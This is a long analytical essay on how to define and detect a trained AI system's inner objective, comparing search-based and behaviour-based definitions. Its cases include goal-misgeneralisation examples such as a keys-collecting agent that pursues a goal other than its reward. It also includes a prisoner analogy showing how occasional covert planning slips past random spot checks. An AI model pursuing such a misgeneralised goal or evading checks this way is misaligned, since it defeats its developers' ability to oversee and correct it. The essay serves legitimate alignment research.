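The goal takes the form of a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. The agent need not be good at pursuing it, so there has to be a prediction for every level of skill. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. This is the policy with the highest *entropy*, a standard measure of randomness, and it avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and its skill. Let Π_U be the set of all these policies. The score of the agent's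 actual policy π is then

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{D}\Bigl(\log\pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\Bigr)\Bigr].$$

D runs over the agent's decisions, Pa_D is the information available to the agent when it makes that decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The first logarithm is high when π′ gives a high probability to what the agent actually does. The second is the score a random guess would get. Taking the maximum selects the level of skill that best fits the agent.

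The simplest example has two actions. A mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left end or the right end with equal probability. It can see where the cheese is, and it goes towards it 80% of the time. Let U be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't, so that the mouse's average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With a single decision, the most random policies all have the form

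$$\pi'(\text{towards})=\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}},$$

where β stands for skill. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it goes to the cheese more and more reliably. The best fit is the value that gives 0.8, which is β = log 2, since 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices under this policy is

$$0.8\log 0.8+0.2\log 0.2\approx-0.50,$$

and a random guess scores log ½ ≈ −0.69. The MEG is the difference, 0.19. The same calculation works for other mice.

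| Behaviour of the mouse | Average utility | MEG for the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| always goes towards the cheese | 1 | 0.69 |
| goes towards it 80% of the time | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| chooses at random | 0 | 0 |
| always goes left | 0 | 0 |
| always goes away from the cheese | −1 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because consistent avoidance is also unlikely to happen by chance. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a policy a negative score. They also prove that multiplying U by a constant leaves the score unchanged, and that the score is zero if the agent can't affect the outcome. The highest possible score grows with the number of decisions, because each decision can provide more evidence of the agent's goal. With ten two-way choices, the score can reach 6.9.

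If the goal is unknown, one can compute the score for each utility function in a class and take the highest. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid world where the agent has to get past a cliff to a goal square while the wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. They tested agents that moved at random a fixed share of the time, from 10% to 90%, and otherwise made the best move for the built-in reward. With 10% random moves, the score was 2.4 for the built-in reward and 26.1 for the highest-scoring utility function that a small neural network could find. With 90% random moves, both scores were close to zero.

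The difference between the two scores at 10% is surprising, because the experimenters built the agent around the reward that scored only 2.4. One likely reason is that MEG assigns lower probability to mistakes that lose more utility, whereas an agent that sometimes moves at random is as likely to step off the cliff as to waste a move. A utility function without a heavy penalty for the cliff could then predict the agent's behaviour better. If so, the goal that best predicts an agent's behaviour can differ from the one its makers gave it, even in a world of forty squares.

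### Changing what the actions do

MEG measures prediction in the situations the agent encounters, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score can change when those situations change. Two almost identical agents may get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to spend their time in different parts of the world. Experiments that change the situation might better distinguish real goals from goals that happen to fit the observed behaviour.

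In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is, roughly, a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects, and they derive an algorithm for finding agents from data. Suppose an experimenter changes the corridor so that stepping left carries the mouse to the right. If the mouse now steps away from the cheese in order to reach it, its policy depends on what its actions do. A wind-up toy that always rolls left would keep turning its wheels in the same direction.

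To test a neural network for an inner objective, the experimenter has to make the change after training. Suppose somebody reverses the controls of the red-door agent at that point. This is the harder test to pass, because the weights are fixed and the network can adapt only if it can detect the reversal, for instance from its own movement in the wrong direction, and has learned to respond to it. Many trained networks would walk into the wall. If the experimenter instead reverses the controls before training, the agent will almost certainly learn to step left to go right, because training reinforces whatever moves lead to reward. Training would adapt even a plain table of moves in this way, so success here is little evidence that the finished network has a goal.

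MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, criticise the earlier definition for a related reason. It requires someone to label certain variables in the causal model as *mechanisms*, the rules that govern other variables, but doesn't specify how to choose them. The mouse in their example counts as an agent in a diagram that includes mechanism variables, but not in an essentially equivalent diagram that omits them. The definition also gives only a yes-or-no answer, whereas MEG measures how goal-directed a system is.

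### The bottle cap

If behaviour alone decides what a thing's goal is, then everything seems to have one. Hubinger and colleagues use a bottle cap as an example of something that optimises for nothing. But one can define an objective that equals 1 if the cap behaves exactly as it does and 0 otherwise, and the cap achieves it perfectly. The same works for a brick or a network with random weights. This problem also arose for the strict definition, with an evaluator that already knew the network's answer. That evaluator could be ruled out because it doesn't run inside the network, but the loose definition applies whatever the mechanism, so it can't rule out these objectives in that way.

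Flint's definition excludes the cap in another way. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. If a molecule gets out, nothing brings it back. Excluding the cap seems right, but this reasoning only rules out things that stay as they are. The ball in the valley still qualifies, though few people would say it has an objective.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum MEG score for *some* utility function over its own actions. They therefore recommend measuring goals over other variables, such as where the cheese ends up, and think that scoring a language model on the text it writes would not be very informative. This is only a partial defence, because the researcher chooses the variables and a bad choice brings the problem back. The mouse that always goes left scores 0 for the cheese, but it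 scores 0.69 for being at the left end of the corridor, as much as the perfect cheese-finder scores for the cheese. A researcher could even model the bottle cap as "deciding" between holding and leaking. Since it always holds, it would score 0.69 for keeping the water in, because the formula doesn't take into account that leaking was never an option.

A more general reply is that a goal has to predict behaviour using a shorter description than a list of the behaviour. Suppose the red-door agent makes 6,000 moves in 1,000 mazes. With four directions, each move takes 2 bits to write down, so the list takes 12,000 bits. If the rule "it takes the shortest route to the nearest red thing" gives the right move 95% of the time, correcting its errors takes about 0.37 bits per move, or 2,200 bits. If stating the rule takes another 1,000 bits, the total is 3,200, which is nearly three quarters shorter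 than the list. For the bottle cap, the list is just "it stays where it is", and the objective of staying where it is can't be stated any more briefly. The cap therefore fails the test, as does the mouse that always goes left.

MacDermott and colleagues say the other way to avoid the problem is to penalise complicated utility functions. They describe similar earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others, which gives simple utility functions a higher prior probability and then calculates how likely an observed system is to be an agent rather than "just a device".

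The reply is good, but comparing a goal only with a list is too easy a test. "It ends up at the lowest point" predicts where the ball in the valley will stop, and it is much shorter than a list of a thousand trials. To exclude the ball, we also have to compare the goal with other short descriptions. "It rolls downhill" is just as short, and it also gives the right answer when there is a ridge in the way, where the ball stops but something working towards the lowest point would try to get round. The same comparison can separate two versions of the red-door agent. In an open room, "it wants red things" and "it turns towards anything red" predict the same path. In a maze where the route to the crate begins by leading away from it, an agent with only that reflex would get stuck against the wall. An agent that goes round must have more than the single reflex. It may be planning or using a richer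 set of reflexes, and the loose definition counts both.

The length of a description also depends on the language. A rule about doors is short in a language that already has the concept of a door and very long in one where a door has to be defined in pixels. This can decide the result when there are only a handful of observations, but it hardly matters with thousands, because the description then saves much more length than a few definitions add. So the reply turns the triviality objection into a question of degree, but it gives no natural threshold above which a system has a goal.

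### Many goals for the same behaviour

Even where attributing a goal clearly helps predict the behaviour, the behaviour may not determine which goal it is. In the red-door agent's training mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" give the same utility to every possible policy, so the formula always gives them the same MEG. Any method that uses only the behaviour in those mazes must treat these two goals alike, and must treat "reach a red door" and "reach something red until next June" the same way as well.

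The grid world with the cliff has an example of this. MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to four and looked at the best policy in each case. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because an easier goal makes success weaker evidence of trying. But the score for the best utility function that their algorithm could find stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always went to the nearest of the goal squares, so it looked just like an agent that cared about those squares alone. (With a single goal square, the true reward even beat the utility function that was supposed to be the best. The search for one can get stuck, and the algorithm guarantees only a lower bound.)

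New situations, such as a maze with a blue door and a red crate, can break such ties. There are always further candidates, though, and some of them are hard to separate by any practical test. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem about goals that are means to other goals. Let S be a set of variables through which all of the agent's influence on a further outcome T has to pass. Then

$$\mathrm{MEG}_T(D)\le \mathrm{MEG}_S(D),$$

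so the agent looks at least as goal-directed towards S as towards T. Suppose there is a coin behind every door, and the agent can affect whether it gets a coin only through whether it reaches a door. An agent that wants only coins will then look at least as keen on doors. They call such means *pseudo-terminal goals*. The experimenter can take the coins away from some of the doors and watch, but first somebody has to suspect that the coins matter.

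Mistaken beliefs also make it harder to infer a goal from behaviour, as with the agent that walks to the crate because it mistakes the crate for a door. Its behaviour in other mazes may reveal the mistake, or may fit a different mistake and a different goal equally well.

This objection is less damaging than the bottle cap objection, because it does not show that the agent has no goal. A defender of the loose definition can say that the evidence so far fits several possible goals and that more tests will rule some out. But the developers may need to know whether the agent will go to the blue door or the red crate, and they can't work that out from the behaviour they have already seen.

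### Three levels of the same worry

The main dispute over the two definitions began soon after the 2019 paper. Barnett argued that the strict definition was too narrow, since it seemed to leave out humans and a simple key-collecting agent. He preferred the term *malign generalisation*, which he took from Hjalmar Wijk and which a commenter traced back to Paul Christiano. The term is defined without reference to search or goals. It applies when developers train a system on one objective and the system, once in use, produces an outcome so bad that they would rather it had failed completely.

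One of the replies distinguishes three levels.

- At the most general level, the model generalises badly in some arbitrary way.
- In the middle, it generalises badly in such a way that it makes sense to call it goal-directed, and its goal differs from the one it was trained on. "Goal" here has the sense of the intentional stance.
- At the most specific level, the model contains an explicit search algorithm, an explicit world model and an explicit utility function.

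The middle level corresponds to the loose definition, and the most specific level to the strict definition. The commenter worries about the middle level, but thinks most readers of the 2019 paper start to worry about the most specific level instead. In the commenter's view, researchers would do better to test their proposed solutions against the middle level.

The levels are not quite nested. A comment under *Selection vs Control* points out that a search takes place within the system's own model of the world. If that model is badly wrong, the system may search hard for good plans and achieve nothing in particular. It would then have an inner objective under the strict definition, but its behaviour would not work towards any goal that an observer could recognise.

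A second commenter, who calls the 2019 paper "our paper", separates two claims that the term "mesa-optimisation" had combined. *Optimisers* is the claim that agents are well described as optimisers, which the commenter is happy to drop. *Mesa≠Base* is the claim that, however one should describe agents, their own goals are in general distinct from the reward. A reply that a later comment attributes to "Rohin" had suggested falling back on malign generalisation until somebody finds a better theory. The second commenter objects that this would also discard Mesa≠Base, because malign generalisation makes no reference to goals and so loses an explanation of *why* a competent system might do so much harm.

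The commenter thinks that Mesa≠Base requires only that we can distinguish a system's goal from the criterion used to select it, and that even the intentional stance allows this. That would answer the objection that it is premature to talk about goals when nobody can define them well. The commenter seems correct, because the red-door agent can have a goal other than its reward on either definition, and the argument that training leaves the goal open does not depend on a search. Barnett thought it would be enough to redefine "mesa-optimizer" through the intentional stance, but the commenter wanted a more neutral term for the gap itself, one that takes no view on what goals are.

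One can expect very capable AI systems to pursue goals without expecting those goals to be neatly stored. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares has often said that most of the alignment problem lies in pointing a powerful mind at anything at all. He denies that every practical AI would have a "goal slot" that developers must fill correctly, which is how some readers understood him. By default, he expects the first such minds to be a tangled mess, with no clearly separate goal that the rest of the system serves, and with behaviour that depends on how the system resolves its internal conflicts over time. He still thinks it will tend to be reasonable to say that such a system pursues an objective, in so far as it can find actions that force the future into a narrow range. This applies the loose definition to a system that might fail the strict one. Soares does expect a fully superintelligent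 system to have settled on a particular goal, at least in its behaviour, and he guesses that its internal structure would by then be tidy as well. A commenter doubts this, because humans seem to remain uncertain among several goals despite their general intelligence.

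## Cases that the two definitions sort differently

Engineers can build a thermostat, a guided missile or a chess program without training it, so any objective these machines have did not come from training. They are still useful test cases because we know how they work and can ask whether a trained network with the same mechanism would have an inner objective. Trained networks and people are harder to judge, since nobody knows in detail how they make decisions.

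### Thermostats, missiles and chess programs

Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the 2019 paper defines optimisation "in a very mechanistic way", so under the strict definition we have to look at what happens inside each device. A thermostat, for example, might turn the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. *Selection vs Control* points out that actual thermostats explicitly represent their target temperature, though one can imagine similar devices with so many sensors and corrections that no single part represents the target. Even an ordinary thermostat has no inner objective in the strict sense, because it never predicts what would happen with the heating on and with it off, and so has no outcomes to score.

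The thermostat comes closer to meeting the loose definition. If somebody opens a window, the heating runs for longer and the room warms up again, and turning the dial changes the target. But calling this a goal adds very little, because the switching rule is just as short and predicts more. If somebody holds a candle under the sensor, the rule correctly predicts that the room will get cold, whereas "it wants the room at 20 degrees" does not. "It wants the *sensor* at 20 degrees" fits the candle case too, but is still no improvement on the rule, so at best the thermostat has a goal in a very weak sense.

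Demski's guided missile is more sophisticated, since it uses a simple world model to track its target. He assumes that it then steers by explicit formulae, though he says he is not sure about actual missiles. Suppose the target is 1 km away and crosses the missile's line of sight at 200 metres per second, while the missile flies at 400. To hit, the missile has to match the target's sideways speed:

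$$400\sin\theta=200,\qquad\text{so }\theta=30^\circ.$$

The missile calculates only this angle. A second, hypothetical missile lacks the formula. It tests headings of 20, 30 and 40 degrees in its world model, predicts that it would miss by about 166, 0 and 183 metres, and chooses 30 degrees. Both missiles fly the same path, but only the second has an inner objective in the strict sense. Under the loose definition, both have the objective of hitting the target, because both correct their course when the target turns.

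If engineers improved the world model so that it could predict a curving target, the second missile would choose better headings straight away, but the first would need a new formula.

A chess program satisfies both definitions. It considers many moves, predicts the positions they lead to, scores those positions and plays the move with the best result. Demski adds that it is also a control process, because every move counts in a real game. However, the two definitions may assign it different objectives. Suppose its evaluator overvalues captured pieces, so the program sometimes takes a pawn and gets checkmated. Its mesa-objective is to reach positions that this evaluator scores highly. An observer who knows only its games would probably say that it is trying to win but sometimes misjudges the position.

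### The grandmaster with one second to move

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a forum essay, gives the example of a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. She probably relies on rules of thumb rather than searching a tree of possible moves. She built up these rules over years of play, often by searching explicitly when she had longer to think. The essay concludes that her decision process approximates optimisation, or at least was shaped by it, but "is not an optimizer itself".

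Under the strict definition, she therefore has no inner objective for this one move if only one move comes to mind. If she thinks of two moves and compares where they lead, she is searching, though only a little. Most play falls in between. The essay notes that strong players dismiss many lines without examining them, and may know the best play for the next five rounds of a familiar position, so they can skip that part of the search. Under the loose definition, the clock makes no difference, because she still protects her queen and tries to win.

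According to the essay, the Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero has a rating of 3055 even without its external tree search, which is higher than the best human players. The essay does not treat this as evidence that the network runs a search of its own, because the network may simulate moves internally or its heuristics may be good enough to give similar results.

### Chests and keys

Matthew Barnett proposed the chests-and-keys environment in 2019, and others later ran it as an experiment. An agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. It picks up any key it comes across, with no limit on how many it can carry. If it reaches a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens and one key disappears. Any key opens any chest. The agent receives a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for keys.

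With K keys and C chests, an agent can open at most min(K, C) chests. Suppose the training mazes have 5 keys and 10 chests. Each key lets the agent open one more chest, and chests are so common that it will usually come across one on its way to the next key, so an agent that concentrates on keys will do very well. Now suppose the test mazes have 10 keys and 5 chests. Only five keys can be used, so an agent that aimed only to open chests would have no reason to pick up more than five, while an agent that had learned to go after keys would keep collecting them.

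*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes training an agent on a maze game adapted from Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with automatically generated levels. The agent was a *feedforward* network, which computes each move in a single pass from the current image and keeps no memory of earlier ones. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which earned it nothing extra and delayed the reward for that chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner.

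Under the loose definition, this agent has an objective, which the paper describes as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Unlike an objective of opening chests, this one predicts the agent's detours for surplus keys.

The paper also formalises this judgement by comparing how probable an agent's path is if the agent is pursuing some goal with how probable the path is if the agent follows a fixed rule from observations to moves. The researchers applied this test to paths that they had constructed themselves in a 20-by-20 grid. The test assigned a probability of 0.9999 to being an agent for a walker that headed efficiently for the goal's old location, and about 0.07 for a walker that moved at random unless it crossed a route it had memorised. Since the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, the case for the keys agent's objective is based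 on observing its behaviour.

Barnett had argued that such an agent would not need to search. It could follow a wall until it saw a key and then move towards the key, perhaps with a very shallow search at the end. Such a network only needs to pick the output with the highest score, which is not enough for an inner objective in the strict sense. But nobody had yet trained the network Barnett described, so his argument shows that a simple rule could produce the behaviour, but not whether the trained agent uses one.

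The keys agent's attraction to the inventory display fits a rule that sends it towards anything that looks like a key. The behaviour also fits an agent that scores predicted outcomes but whose world model wrongly represents the displayed keys as keys in the maze. The researchers did not examine the agent's internals, and they say their work "does not demonstrate or address" mesa-optimisation. A rule without search seems more likely because the task is simple and the network has no memory, but this is a guess.

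Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, had foreseen this difficulty when he responded to Barnett's proposal. He doubted that collecting keys would be enough evidence of mesa-optimisation if the agent's policy was too simple, though he welcomed having a concrete agent to disagree about. A forum commenter who believes they wrote the disclaimer about mesa-optimisation now considers this a question of definition, and thinks it reasonable to call an agent that reliably solves mazes an optimiser even if it does no explicit search.

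The choice of which goal to attribute to the agent also matters. Going to the nearest key and maximising keys can lead to different behaviour when time is short, although one summary of Barnett's argument treats them as equivalent. Suppose the agent has ten moves left, with one key 4 steps to the left and three keys 8, 9 and 10 steps to the right. An agent that always goes to the nearest key gets one, while an agent that maximises keys goes right and gets three. Both would have an objective in the loose sense, and we can tell them apart without knowing whether either searches.

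### Whether humans fit the strict definition

The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* gives the usual reason for regarding humans as mesa-optimisers. Evolution gave the writer hunger, but not the behaviour of opening his fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese, which he worked out for himself. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of one part of the 2019 paper, likewise says that mesa-optimisation seemed to help humans survive in the savanna.

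Barnett thinks that humans clearly don't meet the paper's own definition. He accepts that somebody who lists their options and costs in a spreadsheet and picks the cheapest would meet it, but he thinks that walking around, looking for food, talking and working are mostly different. He thinks the brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives, and that most of the selection happens earlier, when heuristics determine which alternatives come to mind. He also sees little reason to believe that the brain evaluates even these few using an explicit objective function.

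One reader replied that people do sometimes plan deliberately, and the planners of a major terrorist attack must have searched for a plan that served their aims. The reader also asked why an objective function stored in the connections of a neural network should not count as explicit. Barnett answered that "explicit" means that the information is easy to extract, and he predicted that extracting a coherent reward function from a human brain would be very difficult.

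Barnett's requirement seems too strict, because an evaluator in a brain or a trained network can be explicit even if nobody can read it. His point about heuristics is stronger, but it concerns how much people search. Comparing the outcomes of three or four alternatives is still a search, because the strict definition requires only two candidates and sets no minimum for how much of the decision-making must be search.

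A more serious obstacle is that people may not score outcomes consistently. A man might compare two jobs by salary in the morning, then compare them again in the evening by how much free time they allow. He is searching both times, but he may not be using the same evaluator. The strict definition can then fit each decision without giving him one objective that explains them all. The loose definition fits people easily, though it too will usually assign them several goals.

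### Three prisoners

Another reader of Barnett's essay used three prisoners to ask whether it matters that people search only some of the time. Alice is obsessed with escaping, and eats, sleeps and makes friends only as far as it helps her get out. Carol has no plan to escape, but would walk out if she found an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day. He spends about half of the remaining hour watching the guards and exploring the grounds whenever he gets a chance, and the other half in his cell at night, thinking hard about how to break out.

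Bob's daily life resembles Carol's about 96% of the time, but for the prison's security he is much more like Alice. Suppose the prison has five layers of security, each of which works 90% of the time. If the layers fail independently, all five fail together with a probability of

$$0.1^5=0.00001,$$

so the prison holds Carol with 99.999% certainty. The same figure does not apply to Alice or Bob, because each of them can work out how to make all five layers fail at once. Alice will probably find a good plan sooner, but the reader regards this as a difference of degree.

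The example is a good argument against requiring a system to search all the time. A network that compared plans in only a small share of situations could still have an inner objective in the strict sense, and that objective could matter a great deal. It would also be easy to miss. Bob spends one hour a day on escape work, so checking his thoughts at one random moment would have about a 4% chance of catching him at it, and five independent checks would all miss it about 81% of the time.

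According to one reply to the example, the argument for risk does not depend on whether a system is a mesa-optimizer. The three prisoners can't be used to test this, because the two dangerous ones both plan. We can add a fourth, Dan, who planned dozens of escapes when he was younger but now acts entirely from habit. He tries door handles, remembers when the guards change and befriends anyone who has keys, all without comparing one plan with another. He is working towards escape under the loose definition but has no inner objective under the strict one. He is still more dangerous than Carol, though he may be less dangerous than Bob in a new kind of prison where Dan's habits don't work.

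### Heuristics that came from search

Dan, the grandmaster, much of everyday human behaviour and probably the keys agent all raise the same difficulty. In each case, an earlier search, whether by a person's own deliberation, evolution or gradient descent, produced heuristics that now work without it. This is the distinction between direct and amortised optimisation, although these systems may do some of each.

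For people, the answer partly depends on the period we consider. The grandmaster may not search during her one second, but she does during longer games, and what she finds changes her habits. The reader who debated explicitness with Barnett argued that selection may therefore be the most important part of human decision-making, even if heuristics produce most immediate decisions. This argument doesn't directly apply to a network whose weights are fixed after training.

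*Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts that trained networks will use a messy mixture of heuristics and search-like steps, because a network would probably do better by using its limited number of layers for heuristics than for a few steps of tree search. It also claims that current language models do some mesa-optimisation and that more powerful models will do more. This claim is hard to reconcile with the essay's comparison of these networks to a grandmaster who, in its words, is not optimising at that very moment. The claim is plausible if it means that networks can search to varying degrees. But if heuristics count as mesa-optimisation merely because they approximate the results of search, the essay has shifted to something close to the loose definition.

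The essay makes the testable prediction that networks trained on mazes, chess or small optimisation problems, such as choosing the most valuable items that fit into a bag, will use heuristics instead of rediscovering the standard step-by-step algorithms. One commenter thought that a network with enough layers might well learn the standard algorithm for packing the bag. Others cited evidence that transformers run something like gradient descent on examples in their prompts. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues study a game-playing network that they call "a mesa-optimizer model organism", meaning a simple specimen for research.

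| Case | Inner objective, strict definition | Inner objective, loose definition |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No. It stores a target but compares no outcomes. | Barely. It restores the temperature, but its switching rule predicts its behaviour at least as well. |
| Guided missile that steers by formula | No. It calculates one heading and considers no others. | Yes. It keeps correcting its course towards the target. |
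| Chess program | Yes. It scores the positions that different moves lead to. | Yes. It works towards winning. |
| Grandmaster with one second | Not for that move, unless she compares at least two. | Yes. Her habits still serve winning. |
| Chests-and-keys agent | Probably not. A simple rule would be enough, but nobody examined the agent's internals. | Yes. It collects keys even when they are useless. |
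| Human being | Sometimes, when comparing imagined outcomes. One consistent objective is doubtful. | Yes, usually several. |

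## Comparing the inner objective with the outer one

If researchers find an evaluator inside a trained network and work out what it scores, they will want to know whether it matches the outer objective. Hubinger and colleagues write of a "gap" between the two objectives, which suggests that they can be compared directly, and later writers also treat them as comparable. Hanada teaches that the two "only have to agree on the training data", and the survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) defines inner alignment as the alignment between them. *An observation about Hubinger et al.’s framework for learned optimization* objects that it is unclear what agreement would mean, because the two objectives don't score the same kind of thing.

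### Two functions with different domains

The outer objective scores whole models, while the inner objective scores candidates inside one model. In symbols,

$$F:\mathcal{M}\to\mathbb{R},\qquad g_x:\Sigma\to\mathbb{R}.$$

Here 𝓜 is the set of models that training selects from, and F(m) is the outer score of model m. Σ is the set of candidates that one model considers, and g_x(σ) is its evaluator's score for the outcome the model predicts from candidate σ in situation x.

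An agent that reaches the door in 970 of 1,000 training mazes might have an outer score of 0.97, which describes the agent as a whole. Inside that agent, the plan "left, 4 moves" might have a score of 1, which describes only that plan. Similarly, a football club ranks players, and each player ranks the passes open to him. These rankings can't be compared until somebody explains how to derive a ranking of players from a ranking of passes.

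The essay concludes from this that robust alignment is at best a very odd extreme case and at worst impossible. It also rejects what Hubinger and colleagues call *internalisation*, in which training adjusts the mesa-objective towards the base objective until the model is robustly aligned. On this view, any network that optimises is pursuing an objective that nobody explicitly designed. The essay allows that its formalisation may be at fault, and that one could define a comparison for some specific class of outer objectives.

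The two functions have different domains, so they can't be identical, but we might still be able to translate both into functions over a common domain. One reader illustrates this with two robots, one that wants to turn the world into paperclips and another that wants to turn it into staples. Each robot uses its preferences to choose among its own actions, so if the argument about domains were right, we couldn't call the robots misaligned with each other either. The reader thinks we can, because both robots are trying to change the same world, and we can write both sets of preferences as utility functions over states of that world.

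"Risks from Learned Optimization" (Hubinger et al., 2019) already makes such a translation without mentioning it. It gives the base objective in reinforcement learning as generally the expected return, an average that belongs to a whole agent. But in the red-door maze it identifies the base objective with the reward function O_base, which scores what the agent reached in a single episode. O_alt scores the same thing, so the two functions are easy to compare.

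Another reader describes a table of Q-values for a world with three states, which a learning algorithm updates until the entries stop changing, and asks why this system hasn't learned its base objective. In a world this small, one can check every entry against the reward that actually follows, so some learned scores can be compared with the reward. The example doesn't settle much about larger worlds, where training never reaches most states. A system that only looks up scores in a table also has no inner objective in the strict sense.

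### Turning both objectives into utilities

The most detailed reply under *An observation about Hubinger et al.’s framework for learned optimization* translates both objectives into utilities over outputs. For each situation x, let u\*(x) be a function that gives every possible output y a number, in such a way that the outer score of a model is the average number its outputs receive:

$$F(m)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\bigl[u^{*}(x)(m(x))\bigr].$$

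D is the distribution of situations. On the inner side, the commenter gives each output the score of the best candidate that leads to it:

$$u_m(x)(y)=\max_{\sigma\,:\,\varphi(\sigma)=y} g_x(\sigma).$$

φ turns a chosen candidate into an output, as in the formula for search. Both u\*(x) and u_m(x) now take an output and return a number, so we can compare them in each situation.

In the red-door example, suppose an output is a whole route through the maze, and the agent has accurate beliefs and an evaluator for red things.

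| Maze | Route | Leads to | u\* | u_m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| training | left | red door | 1 | 1 |
| training | right | dead end | 0 | 0 |
| training | straight on | dead end | 0 | 0 |
| new | left | blue door | 1 | 0 |
| new | right | red crate | 0 | 1 |
| new | straight on | dead end | 0 | 0 |

The two utilities are the same for every route in the training maze. In the new maze they differ by 1 on two routes out of three, an average difference of about 0.67. If 3 mazes in every 100 were of the new kind, the average difference over all 100 would be 0.02. The average difference therefore gives "agreement" a definite meaning, but only for a particular mix of mazes.

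The translation requires the outer score to be an average over situations. The commenter defends this requirement by noting that gradient descent evaluates models by their outputs on tasks from some distribution. The requirement holds for squared error and for a simple reward, but fails if developers add a penalty on the weights, because two models with identical outputs can then get different scores.

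It also fails for the outer objective in *Alignment via Generalization*, which replaces the single training objective with a collection of requirements. Each requirement has its own loss function, distribution of situations and limit on the average loss. A model's score is the probability that it violates a requirement drawn at random. Suppose one requirement is that the agent may miss the door in at most 5 of 100 equally likely mazes. Missing a fifth door makes no difference, but missing a sixth violates the requirement. The value of a route in one maze therefore depends on what the agent does in the other 99, so no function u\* can give each route a fixed value.

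Treating whole routes as outputs avoids a similar problem. If the outputs were single moves, the value of going left would depend on where the agent went next.

The inner side has difficulties too. The formula assumes that the model always picks its best-scoring candidate, which the commenter admits a real network might not do. If no candidate leads to some output, the commenter sets u_m to a very low number or minus infinity, so any ordinary measure of distance becomes huge or infinite unless we exclude those outputs. The scale is also arbitrary. An evaluator that gives a door 10 and a dead end 3 leads to the same choices as one that gives them 1 and 0, though their scores differ. Comparing which route each utility ranks first, or the whole ranking, is therefore safer than subtracting one utility from the other.

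More fundamentally, the outer score does not determine u\* outside D. If D contains only training mazes, changing the values of u\* in a blue-door maze does not change F(m) for any model. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" are then both correct versions of u\*, and the red evaluator matches one of them perfectly. We can say that the red-door agent has the wrong objective only if we decide how the outer objective extends to new mazes. This is easy here because the reward is a rule that checks for doors, including blue ones.

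### Replacing the evaluator

The commenter who suggested swapping one inner objective for another uses the outer score to judge the result. Let m_g be the model with its actual evaluator and m_{g′} the same model with another evaluator in its place. If

$$F(m_{g'})>F(m_g),$$

then it seems reasonable to say that g is not fully aligned with F. For the red-door agent, replacing "red" with "door" leaves the score in the training mazes at 1. In new mazes with a blue door and a red crate, it raises the score from 0 to 1.

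This test never compares the numbers in the two objectives, so their scales don't matter. It also works for an outer objective such as the limit of 5 missed doors, since it only needs a score for the whole model. The commenter assumes that one can separate how F depends on the model's outputs from any other way it depends on the model, but expects little trouble from this because designers presumably understand their own outer objective.

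The assumption that one can separate the evaluator from the rest of the network is much more doubtful. If the evaluator shares weights with the world model, replacing the evaluator may damage the world model's predictions, which could lower the outer score even if the new evaluator is better.

Even a clean swap of evaluators can give a misleading result. Suppose an agent can plan only three moves ahead and the nearest door is six moves away. An evaluator that copies the reward exactly gives every plan a score of 0, so the agent wanders about. An evaluator that scores nearness to a door leads it to the door. The test would therefore count the exact copy as misaligned, even though the agent fails because it can't plan far enough ahead.

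False beliefs cause a similar problem. The agent that wants to reach doors mistakes the red crate for a door and the blue door for a dead end, so it walks to the crate and scores 0. If its evaluator favoured dead ends instead, it would expect to find one on the left, where the blue door is, and another straight ahead. If it broke the tie at random, it would reach the door half the time, so by this test it would be better aligned if it wanted dead ends.

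The commenter notices that the test's result depends on both the evaluator and how the network searches. They suggest ignoring how this network searches and comparing typical candidates that score well under each evaluator. That would remove the quirks of the search but not the false beliefs, because a candidate's score depends on its predicted outcome. To remove those too, one could give the evaluator accurate descriptions of outcomes and compare its scores with the reward, which amounts to the comparison proposed for the two robots. But the descriptions would have to use the network's own concepts. As the first comment under the essay observes, designers usually write the outer objective to evaluate the world as humans understand it, and a network may have no concept of a door.

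Hubinger's essay *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) handles both of these cases better. It judges a mesa-optimizer by its *optimal policy*, which is how the model would behave if it made no mistakes in pursuing its mesa-objective. If that policy is *impact aligned* with the base objective, the model counts as inner aligned. This solves the type problem, because the outer objective can score a policy. The agent that can plan only three moves ahead counts as inner aligned, and so does the agent with false beliefs, since the best policy for reaching doors does reach doors.

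But the definition is also incomplete, because Hubinger doesn't say what it means for a policy to be impact aligned with an outer objective. He defines impact alignment only between an agent and humans, where it means that the agent takes no actions we would judge to be bad or catastrophic. *An observation about Hubinger et al.’s framework for learned optimization* criticises this omission as leaving out the core of the matter. One natural repair is to require the policy's outer score to be close to the highest possible. The policy that is best for reaching red things passes this test in the training mazes but fails it in the new ones, so one still has to choose which mazes to use.

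### Comparing behaviour alone

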